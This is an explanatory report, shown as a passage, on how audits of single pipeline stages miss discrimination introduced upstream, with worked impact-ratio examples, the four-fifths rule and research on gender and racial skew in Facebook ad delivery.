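# Why Auditing One Component Misses Harms Introduced by Earlier Optimization

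## Decision pipelines and what an audit of one part measures

A decision pipeline is a sequence of stages, each of which decides who or what reaches the next. In hiring, for example, a person has to learn that a job exists, apply, and get past a screening tool and perhaps an interviewer before receiving an offer. Software now makes or shapes many of these decisions, and different companies often run different stages. Audits for discrimination usually examine one stage at a time. Such an audit can measure its own stage correctly and still miss a large disparity introduced earlier, because it leaves out people who never reached that stage.

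In a hypothetical case, an employer advertises a job on a social media platform and sets the targeting so that 10,000 men and 10,000 women are eligible to see the ad. The platform shows it to 6,000 of the men and 2,000 of the women. Of those who see it, 5% of the men and 5% of the women apply, which gives 300 male and 100 female applicants. The employer then uses a scoring tool to hire 10% of each group, or 30 men and 10 women.

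An auditor of the hiring tool finds that it hires 10% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants, and reports a ratio of 1.0, which is exact parity. Among all eligible people, 0.1% of the women and 0.3% of the men are hired, a ratio of 0.33. Both ratios are correct. The whole gap arose before anybody applied, when the platform chose which eligible people would see the ad.

### The stages and who runs them

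*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) divides advertising on platforms such as Facebook into two phases, ad creation and ad delivery. During creation, the advertiser writes the ad, sets a budget and chooses which users may see it (targeting). During delivery, the platform runs an automated auction for each free ad slot to decide which of the targeted users actually see the ad. The platform optimizes for the goal the advertiser chooses, such as views, clicks or sales, and for its own prediction of how relevant the ad is to each user, but not for equal access to advertised jobs.

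| Stage | Who runs it | Goal | Men left | Women left | Women's pass rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Employer, as advertiser | Reach plausible applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 | not measured |
| Ad delivery | Platform | Views, clicks or sales; predicted relevance | 6,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 |
| Application | The person who saw the ad | Own interest in the job | 300 | 100 | 1.0 |
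| Hiring | Employer, often with a vendor's tool | Pick people who will do the job well | 30 | 10 | 1.0 |

A component audit tests one model, tool or decision step, either on the inputs that reach it or on a fixed test set. An end-to-end evaluation measures final outcomes across all the stages for everyone who could have been affected. "Upstream" means earlier in the pipeline than the part under audit, so ad delivery is upstream in an audit of the hiring tool but downstream in an audit of the targeting. Delivery is easy to overlook because it sits between those two parts. An auditor who inspects the employer's targeting sees that it includes 10,000 men and 10,000 women and finds no fault. An auditor who inspects the hiring tool starts from the 400 people who applied. Neither audit covers the delivery step, which narrows the 20,000 people to 8,000.

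*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this idea by defining a pipeline as an ordered list of decision functions, with a rule after each one that either passes a person on or ends the process. If every decision is a yes or a no and only a yes moves a person forward, the paper calls it a filtering pipeline, as in the job example. Other pipelines pass on more information. A parole board, for example, knows the earlier risk score and sentence. Mortgage lending runs in a loop, since a credit score affects who gets a loan and past loans affect the credit score. Bower and colleagues wanted to study the stages separately because, in practice, parties with quite different aims may control them.

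### How stage ratios multiply

The usual yardstick in employment audits is the impact ratio: one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For a filtering pipeline, the end-to-end ratio follows from the ratios of the stages. A person's chance of ending up with the job is the chance of seeing the ad, times the chance of applying after seeing it, times the chance of an offer after applying:

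hires ÷ eligible = (reached ÷ eligible) × (applicants ÷ reached) × (hires ÷ applicants)

For women in the example, this is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001, and for men it is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.003. Dividing the women's figures by the men's at each stage gives the stage ratios, and their product is the end-to-end ratio, 0.33 × 1.0 × 1.0 = 0.33.

Small gaps in the same direction therefore compound into a large one. Three stages that each score 0.8 have a combined score of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. Five have a combined score of 0.33, which is as bad as the skewed ad delivery in the example, even though no single stage stands out.

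Multiplying the stages' impact ratios gives the overall ratio only if the same group is in the numerator each time. Published ratios don't guarantee this, because the group with the highest rate always goes in the denominator. Suppose one stage favors men, with a published ratio of 0.8, and the next favors women by the same margin, also with a published ratio of 0.8. The product of the published ratios is 0.64, but the true ratio of women's to men's chances of passing both stages is 0.8 × 1.25, or 1.0.

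Bower and colleagues give a toy example in which a company has 100 applicants, 90 from a majority group and 10 from a minority, with the same proportion of qualified people in each group. The company interviews 20 applicants and hires 2. In one scenario, minority applicants are three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview, so 15 majority and 5 minority applicants are interviewed. Minority interviewees are then a third as likely as majority interviewees to be hired. The expected hires are 1.8 from the majority and 0.2 from the minority, which is 2% of each group. An audit of the hiring stage alone would find a ratio of minority to majority selection rates of 0.33, although the ratio for the whole pipeline is 1.0. Component audits can therefore flag a gap that another stage cancels, as well as miss one that another stage created.

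The hiring stage in the ad example could make up for the skewed delivery if the employer hired 30 of the 100 women who applied and 30 of the 300 men. But those hiring rates are 30% and 10%, so the ratio in the component audit would fall from 1.0 to 0.33, this time to the disadvantage of men, and an employer who did this on purpose would invite a claim of intentional sex discrimination. Bower and colleagues also point out that a later stage can't always compensate fully, because if the first stage lets through only one or two members of a minority, the second stage can hire no more than that.

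Some people hear of a job from a friend and never see the ad, and the simple product leaves them out. If referrals brought in another 10 men and 10 women from the same eligible population, the totals would be 40 and 20 and the end-to-end ratio would rise to 0.5, although the advertising would be just as skewed. An evaluator has to combine all the routes to calculate an end-to-end figure, but has to measure the ad route separately to assess the ad.

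### The four-fifths rule

In the United States, the common threshold for a worryingly low ratio of selection rates dates from 1978. That year, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, as codified by the EEOC (1978), a selection rate below four-fifths, or 80%, of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines give the example of an employer that hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.5, and adverse impact is usually present.

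Enforcement agencies use the rule as a screen to decide which employers to examine, so a ratio below 0.8 does not establish that an employer broke the law. An employer with such a ratio needs evidence of validity, which shows that the selection procedure relates to job performance. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose procedures show no adverse impact needs no such evidence. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) applied the same framework to software, discussing how to assess adverse impact in selection tools that use AI. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC in 2023, wrote in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

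The EEOC calls the threshold a rule of thumb because it can miss adverse impact and can also flag differences that mean little. One of its illustrations supposes that a ban on applicants with arrest records would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationally. The ratio of their pass rates, 90% to 96%, is 0.94, well above the threshold. But comparing disqualification rates shows that Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and with numbers that large the agencies would find adverse impact. Conversely, an employer who hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.67, which is below the threshold, but four hires are too few for that figure to mean much.

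The rule also misses disparities that multiply across stages when auditors apply it to each stage separately. It flags only ratios below 0.8, so each of the three stages in the earlier calculation would just pass, while the whole pipeline, at 0.51, would fail badly.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, declared the Guidelines unconstitutional on the ground that they attach liability to unequal effects regardless of intent and so push employers toward race-based decisions. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face claims based on unequal effects, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Agencies have nonetheless acted on the new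 policy. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations in July, and the Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) withdrew that department's copy, which had covered federal contractors, effective October 26. The EEOC's copy matters most because it reaches most private employers with 15 or more employees. By October the commission had sent a proposal to rescind it to the White House for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. The National Law Review gave the commission's projected dates as November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the change to take effect. Anyone can still compute the impact ratio, even if the threshold is withdrawn.

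### The choice of denominator

A selection rate is a fraction, and an audit that uses it can detect the exclusion only of people counted in the denominator. The ten women hired in the example are 10% of the women who applied, 0.5% of the women who saw the ad and 0.1% of the women eligible to see it. For men, the figures are 10%, 0.5% and 0.3%. Only the last pair differs, because only its denominator for women includes the 8,000 who were never shown the ad. Neither more data about the hiring tool nor better statistics would reveal their exclusion.

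The Guidelines partly take an end-to-end view. Under their "bottom line" approach, as codified by the EEOC, agencies look first at the total selection process for a job and examine its components only if the total shows adverse impact, with a few exceptions. The total can include an application form, a written test, a medical examination, a background check and interviews, and it combines all the routes to the same job. But it starts with applicants, whom the EEOC describes as people who have indicated an interest in being considered, so it leaves out a woman who never saw the ad.

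Two principles partly cover what happens before candidates are considered. A gap in selection rates too small to fail the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if the employer's own actions disproportionately discouraged one group from applying. And when an employer considers current staff for promotion without inviting applications, its method of identifying candidates is itself a selection procedure. The second principle would fit ad delivery rather well, since delivery also selects who gets a chance to be considered, but the EEOC stated it for internal moves.

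The narrow denominator is defensible because the people who reached a stage are the only ones that stage decided about, and it seems unfair to blame a hiring tool for applicants it never received. A wide denominator also includes the effects of people's own choices. If the women who saw the ad had applied at 2.5% instead of 5%, the end-to-end ratio would have dropped from 0.33 to 0.17 with no change in what the platform or the employer did. A low end-to-end ratio therefore shows that a gap exists, but an evaluator also needs the stage ratios to find where it came from.

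Still, using the narrow denominator can mislead even about the stage being audited. Suppose all 100 female applicants are qualified but only 150 of the 300 men are, perhaps because the platform showed the ad only to women who closely resembled past hires. If the employer hires only qualified people, it hires 30 of 150 qualified men, or 20%, and 10 of 100 qualified women, or 10%. The audit still reports a ratio of 1.0, even though a qualified woman who applies is half as likely to be hired as a qualified man. The Guidelines recognize a version of this problem. They say that a gap of more than a fifth may not amount to adverse impact if special recruiting has made the pool of female or minority candidates unusual.

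A denominator of "everyone eligible" can also leave people out, because it counts only those who remain after targeting. If the employer had excluded half the women in the area from the ad's audience, they would be missing from the eligible population too, and an auditor would have to compare that population with the local labor market to detect their absence.

### Why audits stay narrow

The most obvious reason audits cover only one part of a pipeline is that different organizations own the parts. The employer cannot inspect the platform's delivery system, the platform may never learn whom the employer hired, and a vendor of screening software sees little beyond the applications its customers receive. Each can give an auditor access only to its own part.

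The law also encourages employers to audit one practice at a time. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, a disparate-impact claim depends on whether an employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". The Supreme Court held in 1989 that plaintiffs must identify the specific practice responsible, partly to shield employers from liability for what it called a "myriad of innocent causes" of imbalance in a workforce. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the requirement strictly and would have plaintiffs show, from the first pleadings onward, that outside factors and the employer's other practices did not produce the gap. An employer preparing for such a claim has good reason to test its own practices one by one and little reason to pay for a study of anyone else's.

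End-to-end audits also need data that are harder to get. A component audit of a hiring tool needs each applicant's sex, race and result, which the employer may already hold. An end-to-end audit needs the same facts about thousands of people who never applied and may not know the job existed. Some of the official data on outcomes may also disappear, because the EEOC (2026) voted in July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which employers summarize the race and sex of their staff.

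Outsiders who want to examine ad delivery have had to buy ads to do it. Ali and colleagues had no access to Facebook's algorithm or its user data, so they placed hundreds of their own ads and tracked who saw them. Facebook didn't give advertisers a racial breakdown of an ad's audience, so the researchers had to devise a way to estimate one. They spent more than $8,500 to examine one stage of one platform.

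## Skew added by Facebook's ad delivery under neutral targeting

Before Ali and colleagues bought their ads, other researchers had found that automated ad systems treated groups differently, but couldn't observe the systems at work. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) examined the ads that appear when someone searches for a person's name. Instant Checkmate, which sells public records, ran some ads with wording such as "Trevon Jones, Arrested?" and others that neutrally offered information about the person. Sweeney tested whether the arrest wording appeared more often with names common among Black Americans.

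She started with 63 first names, nearly all from earlier studies of names that parents gave mostly to Black or mostly to white babies, and collected 2,184 full names of real people. In autumn 2012 she searched for each full name once on Google and once on the news site Reuters, which carried ads supplied by Google. On Reuters, Instant Checkmate ads appeared with 488 of the Black-identifying names. The word "arrest" appeared in 291 of those ads (60%), compared with 308 of the 638 ads (48%) for white-identifying names. On Google, 92% of Instant Checkmate's ads for Black-identifying names suggested an arrest record, compared with 80% for white-identifying names, though the second figure is based on only 66 ads. The ads appeared whether or not the company's database held an arrest record for the name.

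One possible cause was how Google chose between versions of an ad. An advertiser could submit several texts for the same search, and Google showed them equally at first, then favored whichever drew the most clicks. If people clicked on the arrest version more often when the name sounded Black, the system would start showing it more often for those names, even if nobody had entered anyone's race. But the advertiser might have submitted more arrest texts for Black-identifying names. Its founders denied this and told Sweeney that they had assigned the same texts to groups of last names, not first names. She left the question open because she couldn't see what the advertiser had submitted or what people had clicked. Her results also concern the race suggested by the name in the search, not the race of the person who saw the ad.

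### A science-careers ad that reached more men

Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, came closer to identifying a cause. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to run the same Facebook ad in 191 countries. The ad showed a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers", and targeted both men and women over 18. The website first offered at most $0.20 per click. In 29 countries, mostly wealthy ones, too few people saw the ad at that price, so the website raised its offer, but never above $0.60.

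Facebook showed the ad about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, or 28% more often to men. The gap was smallest among people aged 18 to 24, at 15%, and largest among those aged 35 to 44, at 45%. (These are impressions, which count every showing of an ad. Reach counts the different people who saw it.)

Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did, 0.167% of the time against 0.131%, which is evidence against the explanation that the system learned to avoid women because they were less interested. Lambrecht and Tucker also rejected the idea that fewer women were available on Facebook. The gap in delivery was not related to national figures on women's education, women's employment or gender inequality, as it might have been if the system had absorbed local attitudes.

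The remaining explanation was price. In separate data on advertising costs, women cost more to reach than men on average, especially in the age group where the STEM ad had the widest gap. Retailers probably compete harder for women's attention because women make more household purchases. Consistent with this, women who clicked on one online retailer's ads were more likely than men to buy something. An advertiser offering 20 cents a click will lose many of the auctions for women and win more of those for men. Men also received more impressions when the researchers ran similar campaigns on three other platforms. Tucker argued in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* that the same prices would affect ads for housing, insurance or jobs in banking.

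Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct the skew by running one campaign for men and another for women, but the platform rejected this because federal law does not allow an advertiser to aim a job ad at only one sex. They also doubted that publishing the algorithm would have helped. The skew came from other companies' bids, which are not in the code, so a regulator reading the code would probably have found only instructions to keep advertisers' costs down.

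The evidence that price explained the skew was still indirect. The researchers ruled out rival explanations and found a pattern in prices consistent with this one, but they did not vary how much the advertiser was willing to spend to see whether the audience changed.

### How the auction chooses an ad

Instagram, which Meta owns along with Facebook, describes the ad auction in its help page *How Instagram ads use machine learning*. The system first gathers the ads whose targeting includes the viewer. It then calculates a "total value" for each ad from the advertiser's bid, an estimated action rate and an ad quality score. The ad with the highest total value wins the space, even if another advertiser bid more.

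The bid expresses what a result is worth to the advertiser, who can name an amount or set a budget and let Meta choose the bids. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a particular person will do what the advertiser wants. The models that estimate it may use the person's activity on and off Meta's services. According to Meta's *Bidding Overview*, an ad meant to increase app installations goes to people who are more likely to install the app. The quality score reflects feedback, such as how often people hide the ad, and features of the ad, such as sensational wording.

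The exact calculation isn't public, but a simplified version shows how skew can arise. Suppose total value is the bid times the estimated chance of a click, and all ads have the same quality score. A job ad bids $1 per click and competes with a retailer's ad for two slots, one on a man's screen and one on a woman's.

| Situation | Viewer | Job ad's estimated click rate | Job ad's value | Retailer's value | Winner |
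|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer pays more for women | Man | 2% | 2.0 cents | 1.5 cents | Job ad |
| Retailer pays more for women | Woman | 2% | 2.0 cents | 2.5 cents | Retailer |
| Model predicts fewer clicks from women | Man | 2% | 2.0 cents | 1.5 cents | Job ad |
| Model predicts fewer clicks from women | Woman | 1% | 1.0 cent | 1.5 cents | Retailer |

In both situations, the job ad reaches only the man, although the employer targeted both people and bid the same for each. In the upper half of the table, the cause is competition for users, and in the lower half it is predicted relevance. Neither requires the person's sex as an input. The retailer might bid more for people who have visited its website, most of whom happen to be women, and the model might predict clicks from the pages that people follow. The auction also exaggerates differences, because the second-highest ad gets nothing.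 The job ad loses the woman's slot entirely when the model predicts that women are half as likely to click. Real auctions involve many people, and bids and predictions vary among them, so the skew is usually partial.

The quality score can affect who sees an ad even if it is the same for every viewer. With an extra 0.6 cents of value, the job ad would win both of the women's slots in the table, and it already wins the men's slots. A poorly rated ad therefore tends to lose the most contested users first. In 2019 Facebook described this factor as including how interesting or useful a given user would find the ad. To the extent that the score varies by user, it can skew delivery just as the estimated action rate can.

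An advertiser's budget can also skew who sees an ad. According to Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling*, the system by default enters an ad in every relevant auction and adjusts its bid over the day to keep spending steady. A small budget will run out after a few cheap wins, so the system can keep the bid low. To spend a large budget, it has to win more expensive users as well. Meta's *Bid Strategy* warns advertisers that costs can rise as the cheapest opportunities run out or as the budget grows. If women cost more to reach, an advertiser with a small budget should end up with a more male audience than one with a large budget, even for the same ad.

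### Testing delivery from the outside

An outsider sees only the final audience, which looks the same whether competition or predicted relevance produced it. Ali and colleagues separated the two with paired-ad tests, which run two ads that differ in one respect and keep everything else the same, so that this one difference must explain any difference in who sees them. A single ad with an audience that is 60% male would prove little, because more men than women might have been online that day. The researchers ran the ads in each experiment at the same time and claimed skew only when ads with the same targeting reached different audiences.

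The researchers needed audiences not selected by sex or interest. Facebook lets advertisers upload lists of people they want to reach, so the researchers generated 20 lists, each with a million random North American phone numbers. Facebook matched each list to about 220,000 users. Because the lists did not overlap, the researchers could also keep their own ads from competing with one another. They restricted the ads to adults in the United States. They also repeated some of the experiments with all American users, in case the lists had affected the results.

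Race was harder to measure, because Facebook broke down an ad's audience by attributes such as sex, age and region, but not by race. The researchers therefore used region as a proxy for race. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to build an audience of 400,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham areas and 400,000 Black voters from areas including Charlotte and Greensboro. If Facebook reported 700 viewers in the first set of areas and 300 in the second, the researchers could estimate that 70% of the viewers were white.

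People in Charlotte may differ from people in Raleigh for reasons unrelated to race, which weakens this method. Ali and colleagues therefore made a second audience with the regions reversed, taking Black voters from Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham and white voters from the other areas. Running an ad to both audiences balances out regional differences. A third, larger audience, with about 900,000 voters of each race, used only the original arrangement. In all these tests, about 10% of deliveries went outside the chosen areas, perhaps because people had moved or were traveling, and the researchers could not assign a race to those viewers.

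The researchers then had to decide whether a difference between two audiences was larger than chance would explain. They used a standard test for comparing two proportions:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached, and p is the share of men in both audiences combined. Suppose two ads reach 1,500 people each, and their audiences are 55% and 50% male. Then p is 0.525. The expression under the square root is 0.525 × 0.475 × (1/1,500 + 1/1,500), or about 0.00033, and its square root is about 0.0182. Dividing the gap of 0.05 by that square root gives a Z of about 2.74.

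The threshold for significance was a Z of 2.576. If the two ads had the same delivery, chance would produce a Z at least that far from zero only 1% of the time. The Z in the example exceeds the threshold, so the difference is significant. The same five-point gap with only 1,000 people per ad would give a Z of 2.24 and fall short. With 150,000 people per ad, even a gap of half a percentage point would be significant, so the size of a gap matters as well as its Z.

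### The effect of budget

Ali and colleagues tested the effect of competition by running one ad several times at each of six daily budgets ($1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50), with the same text, image and targeting. The share of men among the people reached fell from more than 55% at the lowest budgets to less than 45% at the highest.

The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ads targeted all American users and −0.73 with the phone-number lists, where −1 would be a perfect downward line. This experiment isolates the effect of competition fairly well, because an ad has the same content at $1 as at $50, so a difference in its appeal to men and women cannot explain why the audience changed. Unlike in the STEM study, the researchers changed the spending themselves, and the share of men fell as the budget rose, as expected if women cost more to reach.

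The experiment shows that an employer's budget can alter the sex ratio of the people who learn about a job. A large budget does not guarantee a balanced audience, since the most expensive campaigns in this case skewed toward women.

### The effect of content

To study predicted relevance, the researchers kept the budget fixed and changed the ad. They wrote one ad about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics, with the same neutral targeting. The cosmetics ad reached an audience that was more than 90% female. Ali and colleagues give the male share for the bodybuilding ad as more than 75% in one place, more than 80% in another and 91% in a third, but the difference between the two audiences is very large on any of these figures.

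They then tested the ads' components separately. When the ads had no text, no headline and a blank image, and differed only in the website they linked to, the audience was 48% male for bodybuilding and 40% male for cosmetics. Adding the text or the headline changed little, but adding the image restored almost all of the original gap. When the researchers paired each ad's text with the other ad's image, the skew shrank but did not disappear. The ad with the bodybuilding image and the cosmetics text came closest to an even split between men and women.

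Both ads in a pair faced the same rival advertisers, so competition alone cannot explain these differences. The content could have affected delivery in two ways. Facebook's software might have predicted from the image who would be interested, or men and women might have reacted differently to the first showings, and the system then showed each ad more often to the group that clicked on it more.

The skew was present from the start of each run, before many people could have responded, which suggests that it came from Facebook's predictions. In another test, the researchers ran the two ads for about six and a half hours and then swapped their images. The sex ratios reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates showed no significant change.

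One experiment almost entirely removed human reactions to the picture. Image files can store a transparency level for each pixel, so a picture can be nearly invisible while its data remain in the file. Ali and colleagues chose five photographs that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. They targeted themselves with some of the transparent ads and confirmed that a viewer saw only a white square. They then ran 25 ads with the same headline, text and link: ten with the visible photographs, ten with the transparent copies and five with blank images.

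Facebook delivered the transparent images much as it delivered the visible ones. With the phone-number lists, the audiences were about 43% male for the masculine images and 39% male for the feminine ones. With all American users, the figures were 58% and 44%, and the Z for the two sets of transparent images was above 10. Users saw only a white square for both sets, so their preferences between the pictures could not have caused the difference. The researchers concluded that Facebook was classifying images automatically and using the results to steer delivery, though they could not determine how the classifier worked.

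The researchers had to run this test with views as the advertising goal, because when they chose website traffic, Facebook increased the contrast and made the pictures visible again. Predictions about who would like an image therefore seem to have influenced delivery even when the advertiser had not asked for clicks.

The larger gap among all American users fits the researchers' expectation that a bigger audience gives the system more freedom to choose. It also suggests a problem with rules that restrict targeting to prevent discrimination. Ali and colleagues argue that if such rules lead advertisers to select broader audiences, the platform will have more influence over who sees the ads.

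### Job and housing ads

Few people would object if cosmetics ads went mainly to women, so Ali and colleagues next tested job ads, where access matters more. They advertised eleven kinds of job, from lumberjack and janitor to lawyer and AI developer, with links to real listings. For each job they made five versions of the ad, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no person, so that the result would not depend on one model's photograph. They ran all 55 ads for 24 hours with the same budget and targeting, using the large audience of North Carolina voters.

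On average, the lumber ads reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for the supermarket job ads was 85% female, and the audience for the taxi ads was 75% Black. The audience for the janitor ads was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black.

Eleven jobs make 55 possible pairs, so a few comparisons might pass a 1% significance threshold by luck. Ali and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the 1% by 55, which gives a threshold of about 0.0002 for each comparison. Most of the differences in sex and race remained significant. Real differences in interest or qualifications might explain some of the skew, and later experiments tested this directly, but the advertiser in this experiment had asked for the same audience every time.

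The percentages do not give an impact ratio for any single ad, because Facebook did not reveal how many of the white and Black voters on the list it had matched to accounts. Two ads can still be compared, because they had the same eligible audience. The lumber ads reached 28 Black viewers for every 72 white ones, or 0.39 per white viewer, while the taxi ads reached 75 for every 25, or 3 per white viewer. A Black user's chance of seeing the ad, relative to a white user's, was therefore nearly eight times as high for the taxi job as for the lumber job.

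The figures on race are less certain than those on sex. The job ads used only the large voter audience, in which every white voter came from one set of areas and every Black voter from another. If people around Raleigh were more interested in lumber jobs than people around Charlotte, that would look like a racial difference. Regional tastes seem unlikely to explain gaps this wide, but the experiment did not rule them out.

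In the housing experiment, the researchers did guard against this by running each ad to both of the smaller voter audiences, with the regions reversed. The ads offered homes to rent or to buy, at either the cheap or the luxury end of the market. The baseline was a non-housing ad that linked to Google's home page. The audience for luxury rentals was an estimated 27% white, compared with 49% for cheap houses to buy. The audiences differed little by sex.

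Compared with the baseline ad, which was about nothing in particular, the ad for cheap houses shifted strongly toward white users. Its audience was almost evenly split between white and Black users, as the voter lists were, but the baseline ad's audience was roughly 72% Black, about the same as that of the luxury rentals. Black users on the lists may have been easier for Facebook to match, more active or cheaper to reach.

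The job and housing ads show that content affected delivery when competition was equal, but they can't separate the software's predictions from people's responses, since viewers could see and react to everything in them. The transparent images remain the best evidence for that distinction. Prediction and competition also interact. Facebook told advertisers at the time that an ad with a higher relevance score would cost less to deliver, so a low prediction for some group makes its members more expensive for that advertiser to reach, and a small budget reaches fewer of them.

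### Limits of the evidence

Ali and colleagues wrote their own ads and made no claim about job or housing ads in general. Their lumber ads went mostly to white men, but another employer's lumber ads might not. They could observe who saw an ad but not the auctions it lost, the rival bids or the scores that decided the outcome, so they inferred the mechanism from the audiences.

The analysis also left out viewers whose sex Facebook had not recorded, who made up as much as 1% of the total. The racial comparisons covered only Black and white registered voters in a single state, so they could not detect skew affecting Hispanic or Asian users, for example.

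All of the experiments took place on Facebook. The STEM campaigns on other platforms suggest that higher prices for women were not limited to Facebook, but they do not show that other companies classified images in the same way. Since 2019, Meta has changed its software and, under a legal settlement, the way it bids for some kinds of ad. Its current documents still describe an auction based on bids, predicted actions and quality, so skew can still arise in the same ways, but the 2019 percentages do not measure how large the effect is now.

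## Skew in job and college ads when qualifications are equal

Ali and colleagues showed that Facebook sent ads for different jobs to very different audiences, even though the advertiser requested the same audience for each. Facebook could reply that a good ad system should do this. Most lumber workers are men, so more men than women on the platform probably have the experience a lumber company wants, and more may want the work. An audience that is 90% male might then contain most of the people who would apply and get hired. An employer who paid for a balanced audience would spend much of the money on people with no use for the ad.

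In the United States, this reply could also serve as a legal defense. Title VII lets an employer show a preference based on qualifications that a job really requires, and Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, expected platforms to argue that their skew merely reflects such qualifications. (Whether Title VII applies to ad platforms at all is unclear.)

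The reply combines a claim about who is qualified for a job with a claim about who wants it. Researchers have found a way to test the claim about qualifications. The claim about interest is harder to deal with, partly because it isn't obvious that a platform should use interest to decide who sees job ads, even if it can predict interest well.

### When unequal delivery is efficient

According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), skewed delivery is an expected feature of ad platforms because they predict relevance to show users things they care about and to get advertisers more engagement. The paper also found that a government's ad campaign on Google Search skewed consistently toward users Google labeled male.

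An extreme case shows why the argument is appealing. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible to see an ad, and 100 of the men and 20 of the women would click on it. A platform that predicts clicks perfectly shows the ad to only those 120 people. Everyone who wants the ad sees it and nobody else is bothered, but women are a fifth as likely as men to see it. To equalize the rates, the platform would have to show the ad to 80 women who don't want it or hide it from 80 men who do.

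*Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation to estimate what equal exposure would cost. Its model reduces the auction to one decision per ad slot. Showing the ad earns the platform α × p, where α is what the advertiser pays for a click and p is the probability that this person will click. Showing something else earns β, so the platform makes the most money by showing the ad whenever p exceeds β ÷ α.

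In one scenario, α was 1 and β was 0.03, so the platform showed the ad to anyone with more than a 3% chance of clicking. Each person's probability came from a distribution in which most people almost never click and a few click often. The share of a group above the threshold is 1 − 0.03^k, where a smaller k means a less interested group. At the most unequal setting, k was 0.05 for men and 0.005 for women.

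| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of clicking, if shown the ad | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group shown the ad | 16% | 1.7% |
| Share of viewers who click | 29% | 28% |
| Share of would-be clickers who see the ad | 97% | 97% |

Whether this system has a serious problem or almost none depends on the fairness measure. Its impact ratio is very low, at 0.11, but women who see the ad are about as likely to click as men who see it, and a woman who would click is as likely to see it as a man who would. When Baumann and colleagues forced the platform to show the ad to equal shares of men and women, it lost about 4% of its income. Requiring equal click rates among viewers reduced income by about 0.01%, since the rates were already nearly equal.

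However, the argument covers only skew from unequal click rates. In another scenario, men and women were equally likely to click, but rival ads earned the platform more when it showed them to women. The platform still showed the job ad to a larger share of men, as happened with Lambrecht and Tucker's STEM ad. Women's interests can't justify that gap.

The model also assumes that the platform knows each person's true probability of clicking. A real platform has to estimate it from past behavior. If it underestimates women's interest in a job, the women who would have clicked don't see the ad, and the platform doesn't collect the clicks that would correct its estimate.

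Clicks also don't measure everything that users gain from an ad. Baumann and colleagues measured the benefit to users by counting how many people saw the ad, assuming that learning about a job or a home is valuable in itself. By that measure, the women in the table do far worse than the men.

### Pairs of jobs with the same requirements

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann wanted to rule out qualifications as an explanation for skew without knowing which Facebook users were qualified for a job, since outsiders can't find that out. They used paired-ad tests, as Ali and colleagues had, but both ads in each pair offered the same kind of work with similar requirements. The employers differed in how many women they already employed.

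Suppose 60% of the qualified people online at the time are men. If the platform selects for qualifications alone, both ads should reach an audience that is about 60% male, because anyone qualified for one job is qualified for the other. If one audience is 70% male and the other 50%, something besides qualifications must have caused the difference. Researchers can detect this by comparing the two audiences, without knowing what share of the qualified people online are men.

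They chose three pairs:

| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women | Evidence on the workforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (pizza) | Instacart (groceries) | 98% of drivers male at Domino's; more than 50% female at Instacart |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix | 19% of all Nvidia staff female; 35% of Netflix's technical staff female |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (cars) | Reeds Jewelers | 17.9% female at car dealerships; 62% female at jewelry stores |

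Some of the evidence on the workforces is indirect. The Domino's figure comes from a 2018 pay report on stores in Britain, although the job was in North Carolina, and the sales figures describe whole industries, not the two employers. These mismatches are a limited problem because the figures are used only to predict the direction of the skew, and an error in them would make the predicted pattern harder to find.

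The researchers ran the ads in February 2021, spending up to $50 on each, and linked them to real vacancies. They kept the text and images neutral, using a company's logo or a picture of its office. They chose conversions as the goal, which means the platform tries to find people likely to act on the ad, because they expected most employers to do the same. They ran every pair of ads on Facebook and LinkedIn and repeated each test with three audiences, for nine comparisons per platform.

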